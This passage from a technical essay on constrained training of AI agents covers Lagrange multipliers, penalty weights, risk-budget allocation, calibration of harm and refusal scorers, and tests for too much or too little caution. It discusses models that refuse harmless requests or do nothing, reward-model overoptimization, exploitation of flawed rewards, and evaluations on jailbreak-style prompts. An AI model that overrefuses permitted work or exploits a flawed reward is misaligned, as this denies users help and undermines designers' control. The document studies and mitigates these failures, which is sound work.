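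The customer-records agent could use this method to keep its average losses at 0.1 records per night, becoming more careful after a bad week. But the company would need to measure losses reliably while the agent works, and because the multiplier rises only after a loss, it can't protect against a first catastrophe. The method also controls only the long-run average, whereas an agent that keeps track of its remaining budget can plan to stay within the limit in every episode.

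### Penalizing only the excess

The main rival to dual ascent avoids moving multipliers altogether. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train a language model to maximize

U − w · max(0, c − b)

with a fixed weight w, where c is the expected cost and b the budget. As with other penalties on the excess, the weight only has to be large enough.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective is at least as useful as the best policy within the budget, and exceeds the budget by at most ε if

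w ≥ R_max/ε

where R_max is the largest size of the reward. The reasoning is that the agent accepts a penalty only if it gains at least as much reward in return, and the possible gain is limited. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the possible gain is R_max. If rewards can also be as low as −R_max, the gain can be twice as large, so w has to be twice as large too.

In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trying several. A very large weight would make training unstable, because the penalty switches on and off at the limit. In the one-variable example, with a policy step of 0.1 and w = 10, x drops by about 0.6 when it is just above 6 and rises by about 0.4 when it is just below. With w = 100, each drop would be about 9.6, which would take the agent straight to inaction.

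Pandit and colleagues compared their model with one from Safe RLHF, which updates a multiplier. With ties counted as half, people preferred the new model's answers 54 percent of the time for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness. On 120 prompts written to get around safety training, the new model gave 106 safe answers and the Safe RLHF model gave 22, according to the new method's own harm scorer. But Pandit and colleagues changed the scorer as well as the penalty. The old scorer reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless answers, so the better results may come mostly from the new scorer.

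They also criticize Lagrangian methods for guaranteeing safety only on average over training. Their own guarantee applies to the best policy under a fixed objective, which avoids that problem if training finds this policy. But the guarantee limits only the expected cost, so individual answers can still be harmful.

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a penalty on the overrun with a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty responds immediately, and the multiplier removes the remaining violation without an enormous penalty weight. The multiplier also tells designers how much the objective would improve per unit of extra budget, which a fixed penalty on the overrun doesn't.

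### Multipliers that don't reach the policy

The training algorithm can cancel out even a correct multiplier. This can happen in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

If designers subtract the weighted costs before this step, the step changes the weights in unexpected ways. Suppose every attempt in a group reaches the goal, so the attempts differ only in how much lava they touch. Dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to the same size whether the lava multiplier is 0.01 or 10. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* shows that, in general, the effective weight on each cost is its multiplier times the standard deviation of that cost, divided by the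 standard deviation of the combined score. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the effective weights of all the other signals.

The paper's remedy is to standardize the reward and each cost separately and apply the multipliers afterwards. In its grid world, the budgets allowed the agent to touch lava and to run its battery low at rates of up to 1 percent each. When the researchers combined the signals before standardizing them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, so the agent was far more cautious than its budgets required. When they standardized first, the rates rose toward their limits and training varied less between random seeds.

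The researchers also trained a model to plan driving routes, with targets of 99 percent each for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. On a test with real scenes, the model scored 0.774 out of 1 when the signals were standardized separately and 0.743 when they were combined before standardization. Four runs with fixed weights scored between 0.445 and 0.623, below the 0.651 of the model they started from. The best model still clearly missed two of its targets, avoiding at-fault collisions in 95.7 percent of the scenes and staying on the drivable area in 92.8 percent.

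### Budgets for harm and refusal

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) examines a related failure in a model that answers questions about images. Some harmful requests are hidden in the image, for example as a photographed card that names a dangerous activity. The model should refuse these requests without also refusing harmless ones that only look risky.

Han sets two budgets. The model may give harmful help in response to at most 10 percent of harmful requests, and it may refuse at most 10 percent of harmless ones. The second budget limits excess caution directly. The scorer, a small open model not trained for this task, reads each answer and estimates the probability that it is harmful or a refusal. After each training step, dual ascent compares the average of these probabilities with the budgets and updates the multipliers, using a step size of 0.5 and capping each multiplier at 10.

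The first problem is that a scorer can rank answers well and still get the average wrong. Let h be the true rate of harmful answers and b the scorer's average error, so that the scorer reports h + b. The multiplier stops moving when the reported rate equals the budget ε. At that point

h + b = ε, and so h = ε − b.

If a budget is 10 percent and its scorer overestimates harm by 4 points, the actual limit is 6 percent. If the scorer underestimates harm by 4 points, the actual limit is 14 percent. When several scorers overestimate their costs, their budgets are all tighter than stated, and the agent may be much more cautious than its designers intended.

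If a large error puts ε − b below any rate the policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its cap and stays there, acting as a fixed penalty. Several multipliers at their caps add up just as the original penalties did. If the scorer instead underestimates the cost so much that the policy always seems to be within budget, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

Han's scorer overestimated refusals by 16 percentage points, which put the effective limit at minus 6 percent. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3 in every run, although an independent judge found that the model refused only about 2 percent of harmless requests. This pressure against refusing largely canceled the effect of the harm budget.

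To confirm the explanation, Han distorted the probabilities from a second scorer, Jev, without changing the order of the answers. Raising every probability to the power 0.3 made it larger, and both multipliers climbed to their cap of 10. Cubing the probabilities made them smaller, and the harm multiplier returned to zero. The final rate of harmful answers was then 12.2 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the undistorted scorer. Each result occurred with all three random seeds.

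The remedy is to calibrate the scorer. Han had another model label a few hundred training answers and fitted a rising step function from the scorer's probabilities to the labeled rates. This reduced both average errors to about 1 point. The answers came from various stages of a training run without budgets, because the scorer's error on harm changed as the policy changed.

Han applies the step function only to the penalty and to the rate that dual ascent compares with the budget. The basic reward uses the raw probabilities, because a step function gives many slightly different answers the same score, and GRPO needs the scores to differ. In a test with Jev, calibrating the basic reward as well raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.7 to 7.0 percent.

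The second problem is the one that *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* describes, in its purest form. On a harmful request, the basic reward is 1 − p, where p is the scorer's probability of harm. With the penalty, it becomes

1 − p − λp = 1 − (1 + λ)p.

Every answer in the group has the same factor of 1 + λ, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Even with the calibrated scorer, where the cancellation is no longer exact, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without making the model safer. The model gave harmful answers to 10.2 percent of the test requests, compared with 8.9 percent for standard GRPO without budgets. Han therefore standardizes each signal separately or skips the division.

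The next table gives averages over three seeds for the version with separate standardization. The main test has 1,037 harmful requests. HADES is another set of attacks, which Han did not use in training or calibration.

| Training method | Harmful answers, main test | Harmful answers, HADES | Harmless requests refused | Final refusal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no budgets | 8.9% | 28.9% | 1.3% | None |
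| Budgets, uncalibrated scorer | 7.6% | 23.6% | 2.7% | 2.42 |
| Budgets, calibrated scorer | 4.8% | 12.8% | 4.0% | 0.00 |

Calibration reduced harm in every seed. Refusals rose slightly in this test of 100 harmless requests but stayed within their budget. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful answers to 5.0 percent but made it refuse 25 percent of the harmless requests. The budgets therefore achieved about the same safety with far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

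The calibrated model was also safer than its harm budget required. In one run, 3.2 percent of its answers to harmful training requests were harmful over the last 20 steps, against a limit of 10 percent. This is probably because multipliers fall slowly. When the measured rate is 5 percentage points under budget, a step size of 0.5 lowers the multiplier by 0.025 per step, and training lasted only 80 steps. The 4.8 percent therefore partly reflects a multiplier that was still high from early in training, and a longer run might use more of the budget.

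The study is small and mostly concerns a model with 2 billion parameters. Its harm rates depend on an automatic judge, but one person checked 200 answers and largely agreed with its ratings, and the main comparisons held with a second judge that was given the images. In one test on a model with 8 billion parameters that already met the budget, the calibrated method left the model unchanged, while the uncalibrated one raised the share of harmful answers from 3.7 to 4.7 percent.

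Han also tested whether a fixed weight could replace the budget once dual ascent had found a good multiplier. With Jev as the scorer, the harm multiplier rose to 2 and then fell to 1.42 by the end of training.

| Harm multiplier | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% |
| Adjusted by dual ascent | 7.6% |
| Fixed at 2, the peak | 8.1% |
| Fixed at 1.42, the final value | 12.0% |

A fixed weight of 2 nearly matched the budget, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. This supports the view that a budget is a penalty with the right weight. But the multiplier's final value, which a designer would naturally choose as the fixed weight, did almost nothing. A designer could see the better weight only in the path the multiplier took during dual ascent. The weight also didn't carry over to the other scorer. With the open model, a fixed weight of 2 left harmful answers at 9.7 percent,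 while the calibrated budget reduced them to 7.1 percent in the comparable run.

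## Dividing an overall allowance among the mechanisms

Dual ascent enforces the budgets designers give it, but someone still has to choose them. A company may know only that it will accept trouble on one night in 100, and must turn this into separate limits on impact, divergence and risk. To solve this budget allocation problem, designers need a common unit or an overall target, some knowledge of how often the mechanisms' failures coincide, and a rule for deciding which mechanism gets a larger budget.

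### Splitting a probability

Probability is the easiest case because all failures can count in the same unit. Suppose the company sets a threshold for each of the three costs and calls a night a failure if any cost exceeds its threshold. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the three ways to fail. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, is

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃).

If the limits on the three probabilities add up to 1 percent, the agent fails on at most 1 percent of nights, regardless of how the failures are related.

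A smaller allowed probability of exceeding the threshold requires a wider safety margin. If a cost is normally distributed around its planned level, the margin is a multiple of the standard deviation. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 2.71 standard deviations 0.33 percent of the time. With a threshold of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a limit of 0.33 percent, the agent therefore has to plan for a cost of at most 7.29.

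| Limits on the three probabilities | Impact margin | Divergence margin | Risk margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33%, 0.33%, 0.33% | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 0.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 2.41 | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| 1%, 1%, 1% (only if all failures coincide) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The better split depends on how much each margin reduces the agent's usefulness. Suppose each standard deviation of margin reduces it by 8 points for impact but only 1 point for divergence or risk. The even split then reduces usefulness by 27.1 points and the uneven one by 25.5. The best possible split, about 0.83 percent for impact and 0.08 percent each for divergence and risk, is barely better than the uneven one, so designers don't need to find it exactly.

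The choice matters more if large deviations are common. If a cost exceeds its planned level by more than s units with probability 1/s³, a limit of 0.33 percent requires a margin of 6.7 units, a limit of 0.8 percent a margin of 5, and a limit of 0.1 percent a margin of 10. At the same prices per unit, the margins total 66.9 points under the even split and 60 under the uneven one. Heavy tails also sharply increase the margins needed when an allowance is divided into many small shares. If the 1 percent has to cover three mechanisms for 365 days, it is divided into 1,095 shares. The margin for an equal share then rises from 2.7 to 4.3 standard deviations in the normal case, but from 6.7 to 48 units in the heavy-tailed one.

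### How much the union bound wastes

The union bound counts a night with two failures twice, but this hardly matters if the three failures are independent. Splitting a 1 percent allowance evenly then gives a true failure probability of 0.997 percent, and using the remaining 0.003 percent would reduce the margin only from 2.713 to 2.712 standard deviations.

If the three failures always happen together, each could have the full 1 percent, so the even split wastes two thirds of the allowance. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) find that, with N limits, complete overlap wastes (N − 1)/N of the allowance and mutually exclusive failures waste none of it. They plan routes for vehicles, and expect most practical problems to be closer to the mutually exclusive case, since a vehicle can't hit two separate obstacles at once.

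Caution mechanisms may well be closer to the first case, because a single reckless plan can have high impact, high divergence and high risk. Dividing an allowance can then bring back stacked conservatism. Three budgets of 6 on the same quantity act like a single budget of 6, but dividing a total of 6 equally among them lowers the limit to 2. Adding a fourth, near-duplicate mechanism would also cut each equal share of the 1 percent from 0.33 to 0.25 percent. Designers can avoid this by assigning a single share to each group of mechanisms that fail together.

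They can also estimate the overlap. For two kinds of failure,

P(A₁ or A₂) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) − P(both).

If two kinds of failure happen together on 0.5 percent of nights, limiting each to 0.75 percent still keeps the share of nights with any failure at 1 percent. With more kinds of failure, the individual probabilities can add up to the overall limit plus E, where E is the total double-counting from nights with more than one kind of failure.

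E depends on the agent's plan, and the plan depends on the limits. Jia, Hug and Shen (2020), in *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF*, handle this circularity for a power grid, where operators must keep the flows on several transmission lines within capacity despite uncertain wind. The method draws thousands of possible forecast errors and finds a first plan using an even split of the allowance. It then tests the plan against those errors and counts how often each line exceeds its capacity, alone and together with others. From these counts it estimates E and divides the enlarged allowance in proportion to each line's failure rate. It finds a new plan under the new split and repeats the process until the cost settles.

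In a test that allowed overloads 5 percent of the time, generation cost 33,124 with the plain union bound, 32,273 with the new method and 30,863 with no limit on the lines. The new method removed about 38 percent of the cost that the line limits added under the union bound. Most of the improvement came from dividing the allowance better, and less from estimating the overlap.

Jia and colleagues tested an older method that estimated the overlap without updating it for the final plan, and it exceeded the overall limit in some hours. The plain union bound is safer for rare disasters, because few samples contain even one failure and fewer still contain two at once. If two failures coincide once in 100,000 nights, most sets of 20,000 samples, the number Jia and colleagues used, would not include such a night.

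### Moving the allowance to where it helps

Ono and colleagues illustrate the value of an uneven split with a racing car whose probability of hitting the wall must not exceed 0.1 percent. Driving close to the wall shortens the path at a corner but gains nothing on a straight. A good driver therefore keeps a narrow margin at the corner and a wide one elsewhere.

In 2008, Ono and Williams introduced iterative risk allocation, a way to find such splits. It begins with any split, such as an even one, and finds the best plan within it. It then calculates the probability of failure for each limit under that plan to see which limits bind and which have allowance left over. It divides part of the unused allowance among the binding limits and finds the best plan again, repeating these steps until the plan no longer improves.

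Suppose only the impact limit binds for the customer-records agent, and its plans use 0.03 percent for divergence and 0.03 percent for risk. If the procedure takes back half the unused allowance each round, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Impact share | Divergence share | Risk share | Impact margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% | 2.71 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 2.49 |
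| 3 | 0.78% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 2.42 |
| 4 | 0.86% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2.38 |

A round can never make the agent less useful. The slack limits still cover what the old plan uses, and the binding limits have grown, so the old plan remains available. But the procedure can stop too early. Once every limit binds, there is no unused allowance to take back, even if moving allowance from one binding limit to another would make the agent more useful.

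Ono and colleagues avoid this by choosing the plan and the split in the same optimization. If errors are normally distributed and limits are below 50 percent, the margin falls more and more slowly as the share grows, so the combined problem stays convex as long as the area the vehicle may use is convex. Obstacles make the problem non-convex because the vehicle has to choose which side to pass on. To handle obstacles, Ono and colleagues search over these choices and discard groups that cannot beat the best plan found so far.

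The method was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to get around an obstacle in ten time steps while keeping the probability of failure to at most 1 percent. The cost measures how much the vehicle has to accelerate, and the figures are averages over 100 random obstacle positions.

| Method | Probability of failure | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed even split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
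| Optimized split | 0.95% | 0.672 | 25 seconds |
| Optimized split, with corrections along the way | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Estimate from 100 random samples | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

The even split used only about a fiftieth of its allowance. The optimized split had a lower cost in all 100 cases, but the average reduction was only 7 to 8 percent, so a large unused allowance may not mean a large loss of usefulness. The sampling method had the lowest cost because it exceeded the limit by a factor of 12.

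In a simplified version of the same task, Ono and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for entering the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6 to 100 percent, depending on where the obstacle was. With a penalty of 100, it ranged from 0.9 to 12 percent. A company that has promised a failure rate of 1 percent could not rely on either penalty.

A fixed split also gives an obstacle the same share of the risk whether it is near or far away. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, therefore divide the risk again at every step as the vehicle moves. Their method uses conservative approximations to choose the split together with one of 125 prepared rules for how strongly the vehicle corrects its errors. Earlier methods alternated between choosing the split and choosing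 the rule, which doesn't guarantee even a locally best result. With one obstacle, the fastest version of the new method took an average of 0.35 seconds per step, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule in turn.

The customer-records agent could redivide its allowance each night in the same way, giving more to impact when backups are fresh and less when they are old. However, all these methods need a model that predicts the probability of each failure, which is much easier to build for a vehicle in the wind than for an agent that uses a company's software.

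### Failures that should not share an allowance

A single probability treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure of the risk mechanism means losing the database and a failure of the divergence mechanism means using an odd procedure, the company wouldn't want the agent to trade one for the other.

Ono and colleagues set a separate total for each kind of failure. In their simulated air taxi flights, the aircraft is allowed a 10 percent chance of missing the correct runways, a 10 percent chance of missing the scenic area and a 0.01 percent chance of entering a no-fly zone. The planner divides each total among the moments of the flight, but it can't use the runway allowance to fly closer to a no-fly zone.

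On the first route, the three failure probabilities were 9.1, 8.5 and 0.003 percent, and the plan's cost was 27.5. A planner that ignored uncertainty lowered the cost to 24.2, but it entered a no-fly zone 37 percent of the time and almost always missed its runways. The company could likewise set one total for irreversible losses and another for minor mistakes, and let the agent divide each total but not shift allowance between them.

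### Reading the split from the multipliers

Impact and divergence have no common unit, so designers can't add them up. But they can compare how much usefulness the agent would gain from loosening each budget, which the multipliers measure.

Suppose the agent's usefulness is

10x − x²/2 + 6y − y²/2

where x is the impact it uses and y the divergence. Suppose also that the company finds one unit of each equally worrying and allows 8 units in total.

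| Impact budget | Divergence budget | Usefulness | Impact multiplier | Divergence multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 48 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 51 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 52 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 51 | 3 | 5 |

With an even split, another unit of impact allowance adds about 6 points and another unit of divergence allowance adds about 2, so designers should move allowance from divergence to impact. They can stop when the multipliers are equal, because moving a little more would gain nothing. If a budget is slack and its multiplier is zero, they can reassign the unused part without losing points.

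The rule depends on the company's judgment that one unit of impact is as worrying as one unit of divergence. If a unit of divergence were twice as worrying, the constraint would be x + 2y ≤ 8, and the divergence multiplier should be twice the impact multiplier. The best budgets would then be 7.2 for impact and 0.4 for divergence. No training run can determine this weighting, because it expresses how much the company minds each kind of trouble.

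Multipliers also describe only small changes. Ono and colleagues simulated a vehicle that could cross a room through a narrow passage or take a longer way around. With collision limits of 0.1 and 1 percent, it took the detour, at costs of 3.84 and 3.64. With a limit of 10 percent, it took the passage, at a cost of 1.21. The multiplier at 1 percent would reflect only the small reduction in cost from a slightly tighter detour, not the larger reduction from switching to the much shorter route. Near-duplicate budgets cause another problem, because loosening one of them gains nothing while the others still hold.

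The most serious weakness is that a multiplier measures the benefit of loosening a budget but not the harm. If the reward is flawed, the budget with the highest multiplier may be the one that stops the agent from exploiting the flaw. Equalizing the multipliers would then give the most room to the mechanism that most needs to be strict. Designers can reduce this danger by setting a ceiling for each budget in advance and using the multipliers only to divide the allowance below those ceilings.

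### Loosening limits at a stated price

Sometimes no useful plan meets all the budgets, as with the unfamiliar, sweeping and unprotected plans. Resilient constrained learning lets the optimizer loosen the budgets, but makes it pay a price that the designer has stated in advance. Let ζₖ be the amount by which it loosens budget k, and h(ζ) the total price. The agent then has to

maximize U − h(ζ) subject to cₖ ≤ bₖ + ζₖ and ζₖ ≥ 0 for every k.

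Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, apply this idea, which Hounie and others had proposed a year earlier. The optimizer loosens a budget until the usefulness gained from a little more room equals the price of that room. During training, each ζₖ follows the update

ζₖ ← max(0, ζₖ + η(λₖ − h′ₖ))

where η is a step size, λₖ is the multiplier and h′ₖ is the current price of a little more room. A budget that is very hard to meet has a high multiplier, so the optimizer loosens it further than the others. The multipliers themselves follow dual ascent with the loosened budgets.

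In the earlier one-variable example, usefulness is 10x − x²/2 and the budget on x is 6. If the penalty for loosening the budget by ζ is ζ²/2, the optimizer loosens it by 2 and the agent chooses x = 8. If the penalty is three times as large, the optimizer loosens the budget by only 1.

A penalty on the squared excess would give the same results, because penalizing the loosening of a limit has the same effect as penalizing the excess over it. A squared penalty loosens every binding budget slightly, whereas a constant penalty of 4 or more per unit would leave the budget at 6. Firm requirements therefore need a penalty that is high from the first unit, or no option to loosen them.

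Suppose the three plans that each break one budget lose 1 point for every unit of loosening. The unfamiliar plan is 4 units over its divergence limit, so it scores 7 − 4 = 3. The sweeping and unprotected plans are each 5 units over a limit and score 2, so the agent takes the unfamiliar plan. If the deduction is more than 1.75 points per unit, all three plans score below zero and the agent does nothing. The company still has to decide how bad each violation is, as it would with penalty weights, but the deductions don't affect plans within the budgets. The final values of ζₖ also show how far the agent departed from each limit.

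Hounie and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and weather. They minimized the average error while limiting the error at each future time step. They report that, across eight types of model and nine datasets, errors became more even while average accuracy stayed about the same. They also note that very strict limits weaken the theoretical guarantees for new data, because they get worse as the multipliers grow. A high multiplier may therefore be a sign that the agent will exceed its limit once deployed.

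### Capping each mechanism's influence

Even naming a limit can be hard. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot whose designers can't tell in advance how much effort its motors will need. The paper instead suggests limiting how far each objective can move the policy in one training update.

Let π be the current policy and Qₖ(a) the expected return on objective k from taking action a. For each objective, the method finds a separate policy qₖ to

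maximize Σ qₖ(a)Qₖ(a) subject to D(qₖ‖π) ≤ εₖ

where D is the KL divergence. The solution has the same form as the policy under a KL budget. The method divides the returns by a coefficient ηₖ, which plays the part of β, and chooses it so that the divergence equals the limit. It then trains one new policy to match all the qₖ as closely as possible. These limits apply to the distance from the previous policy, whereas a divergence budget applies to the distance from a fixed reference policy.

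The units of each objective no longer matter. If a designer multiplies all the returns on one objective by 20, its ηₖ also grows by a factor of 20, and qₖ stays the same. Abdolmaleki and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice among three actions scored on two objectives. When both objectives had similar scales, weighted sums and separate KL limits led to similar policies. After the first objective was multiplied by 20, the agent with weights favored it even when the weights gave priority to the second, while the agent with KL limits didn't change its choice.

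The same held in a simulation of a running humanoid with a penalty on energy use. When the penalty was made ten times larger, agents trained with weighted sums no longer ran well, but agents trained with KL limits still did. The ratio between the limits mattered most. On a benchmark where an agent trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, similar ratios gave similar behavior even when the limits themselves varied fivefold.

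However, the method doesn't prevent stacked conservatism. If the new policy can take any form, the best match to all the qₖ is their average, so every objective affects the result. Suppose an agent acts half the time and does nothing the other half. Its task objective favors acting, three caution objectives favor inaction, and each of the four has a limit of 0.01 nats. The task objective's policy would raise the probability of acting by about 7 percentage points, and each caution objective's policy would lower it by about 7. Their average lowers it by about 3.5 points, and further updates keep lowering it.

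For small limits, an objective's influence is proportional to the square root of its limit. The task would therefore need a limit more than nine times each caution objective's to outweigh all three combined. Designers who want the mechanisms to count as one objective have to set their KL limits together, as with penalty weights. These limits also don't bound the final impact or risk. Abdolmaleki and colleagues observed that a very strong preference for low energy use or little "pain" (a penalty for hard collisions) leads to a policy that never moves.

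### Limits found one at a time

Designers often tune each budget separately and then combine the results. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that tuning the budgets together works better.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a person's reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged six other measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for true quality. Training on either reward alone first raised this score and then lowered it.

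The researchers recorded the value of each reward at which quality peaked. They also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and its highest point did not match the two separate peaks. The rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the best value for each depends on the value of the other.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained models to stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while reaching a target on each reward. Averaged over five random seeds, quality was better with the jointly chosen targets than with the separately chosen ones. Lowering the joint targets by 10 percent made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10 percent made the model optimize the rewards beyond the point where they were useful. They also tried maximizing the rewards with a cap on each, the version closest to a set of budgets. It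 did less well, which they attribute to oscillating multipliers.

With five possible values for each of three budgets, designers need 15 runs to tune the budgets separately, but 125 to tune them jointly by trying every combination. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find their two targets, but also tested a method that needs only one. It uses the Nelder-Mead algorithm, which searches without calculating gradients. For two targets, the algorithm keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. It replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the triangle, goes further in that direction if the result is good, and shrinks the triangle if it isn't. The model trains toward each new pair in turn, and the quality score then determines the next move.

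This single run was twice as long as a normal one but reached good quality with far less total training. Some searches ended at a local peak. The researchers started with targets near the original model's scores because otherwise the algorithm proposed combinations that the model couldn't reach. They caution that the range of workable targets was small, so the first triangle may already have contained a good pair.

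The study used one small model, one dataset and an automatic quality score that didn't represent human preferences. The limits it set were targets for proxy rewards, not for impact or risk. But the study's explanation is that the best value for one limit depends on the others when the quantities are correlated, and this applies to caution mechanisms too. A search over their budgets also needs a measure of harm, because optimizing only for usefulness would loosen every budget.

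### Several limits in later training

Later studies have trained models with several limits at once, but have mostly given every limit the same value. In Han's study, the scorer's errors made one of two equal budgets impossible to meet. Moving allowance from the other budget would not have corrected the scorer, so designers should calibrate their scorers before dividing the overall allowance.

The driving model in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* had three targets of 99 percent each. By the union bound, meeting all three would guarantee only that at least 97 percent of scenes had none of the three failures. To guarantee 99 percent with equal targets, each target would have to be 99.67 percent. The best model clearly missed two of its targets, and even if it met the third exactly, the bound would guarantee only 87.5 percent.

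## Testing the finished agent for too much and too little caution

An agent that stays within every budget can still be too cautious, for example if the limits include extra margins, or too reckless if the limits miss part of the harm. Designers should test for both before release. They can reuse the method they used to decide which penalties to convert, and can now also check how much of each budget the agent uses and the values of the multipliers at the end of training.

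### Removing one budget at a time

The designers run the agent with all its budgets, with none, and with each budget removed in turn, which makes five runs for three budgets. If the agent accepts its limits as inputs, they can remove a budget without retraining by setting it very high. In every run they record usefulness, each cost, and the actual harm, measured by a method not used in training.

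The next table shows the usefulness that the earlier example plans would give in such a test.

| Plans and budgets | All three | Without impact | Without divergence | Without risk | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four plans, budgets of 4, 2 and 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Original four plans, budgets of 3, 2 and 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar, sweeping and unprotected plans, budgets of 4, 2 and 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

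In the first row, removing any one budget changes nothing, because the other two still rule out the extreme plan. But removing all three would produce an agent that rebuilds the database overnight, so when single removals have no effect, designers should also test removing budgets in groups. In the second row, only the impact budget restricts the agent, so the company should ask whether it really needs a limit of 3. In the third row, every removal restores full usefulness, so the budgets conflict and the company has to choose which one to loosen.

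Designers can also plot usefulness against the number of mechanisms, averaged over all combinations of each size. In the one-variable example, summed penalties give 50, 42, 18 and 0, a drop that soon steepens, while budgets give 50, 42, 42 and 42. The three conflicting plans give 7, 7, 7 and 0. If usefulness falls by a similar amount with each added mechanism, the mechanisms probably restrict different parts of the work.

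The plot needs a second line for harm. If a new budget lowers usefulness but not harm, its caution is wasted, at least in the situations tested. If neither changes, the budget is slack or duplicates another.

### Unused allowance and multipliers

| Share of budget used | Multiplier | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Positive and steady | The budget binds |
| Much less than all | Zero | The budget is slack, or another one holds the agent back |
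| Much less than all | Positive | Training stopped before the multiplier had come down |
| More than all | Still rising | Training was too short, or no policy can meet the budget |
| More than all | At its cap | The cap is too low, or no policy can meet the budget |

An agent can leave part of its cost allowance unused without being less useful. *CSPO* trained agents on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The final cost was between 23.4 and 24.5 on five tasks and between 4.8 and 18 on the other four. Among those four, a running humanoid used 18 and still earned more reward than any other method that met the limit, but the HalfCheetah running robot used 15.5 and earned 30 percent less than a rival method's agent, which used 20.3. Designers can check whether an agent could do better within the limit by training again with a different method or a longer schedule.

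A budget is useful only within a certain range, which designers can find with two extra runs. One run minimizes the quantity being limited and ignores usefulness, and the other maximizes usefulness with no limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) gives an example with a simulated drone. Before each flight, a program picks one of six controllers to bring the drone to a height of one meter. Fast controllers track the target well but make the drone overshoot it. The lowest achievable average overshoot is 0.44 cm, and the policy that tracks best without a limit overshoots by about 2 cm. A budget below 0.44 cm is therefore impossible to meet, and one above about 2 cm has no effect.

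| Overshoot budget | Lowest tracking error within the budget | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| 1.75 cm | 0.125 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |

The multiplier is more than 50 times as high near the lower end of the range as near the upper end. A company that sees a multiplier this high should check whether it meant to set a limit so close to the minimum.

The same study shows that a low cap on the multiplier can make an achievable budget look impossible. Its second test involved choosing thermostat schedules for a building, with a limit of 10 on daily discomfort (degrees outside the comfortable range, times hours). Meeting this limit required a multiplier of 0.31. When the researchers capped the multiplier at 0.1, discomfort stayed near 29 for the whole run. With a cap of 5 or 10, discomfort settled close to the limit. Designers should therefore raise the cap before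 concluding that no policy can meet a budget.

### Margins that multiply inside a budget

Budgets keep the caution of several mechanisms from adding up, but caution can still compound within a single budget. Suppose the company estimates the damage from a night's work by multiplying three uncertain factors: the number of records the agent touches, the chance of an error in each one, and the damage per error. To be safe, its engineers set each factor at its 95th percentile, which it exceeds only 5 percent of the time. The result is far above the 95th percentile of the total damage, because three independent factors are rarely all high on the same night.

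The effect is easy to calculate if the factors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. Let each logarithm have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The logarithm of the engineers' estimate is then

3(μ + 1.645σ) = 3μ + 4.93σ.

The logarithm of the actual cost has an average of 3μ and a standard deviation of √3σ, or 1.73σ. The estimate is therefore 4.93/1.73 = 2.85 standard deviations above the average. This is the 99.8th percentile, so the cost exceeds the estimate on about 0.2 percent of nights, not 5 percent. With two factors the estimate is at the 99th percentile, and with four it is at the 99.95th.

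These percentiles don't depend on σ, but the size of the overestimate does. The estimate is exp(2.09σ) times the true 95th percentile, or 2.8 times for σ = 0.5 and 8 times for σ = 1.

Other teams may then add their own margins. Suppose in the one-variable example each unit of x has a cost of 1 at the 95th percentile, the budget is 6 and σ is 0.5. One team estimates the cost from the three pessimistic factors, another tightens the limit by 20 percent in case the agent behaves worse on new data, and a third makes the agent stop at 90 percent of whatever limit it receives.

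| Margins | Highest x allowed | Usefulness |
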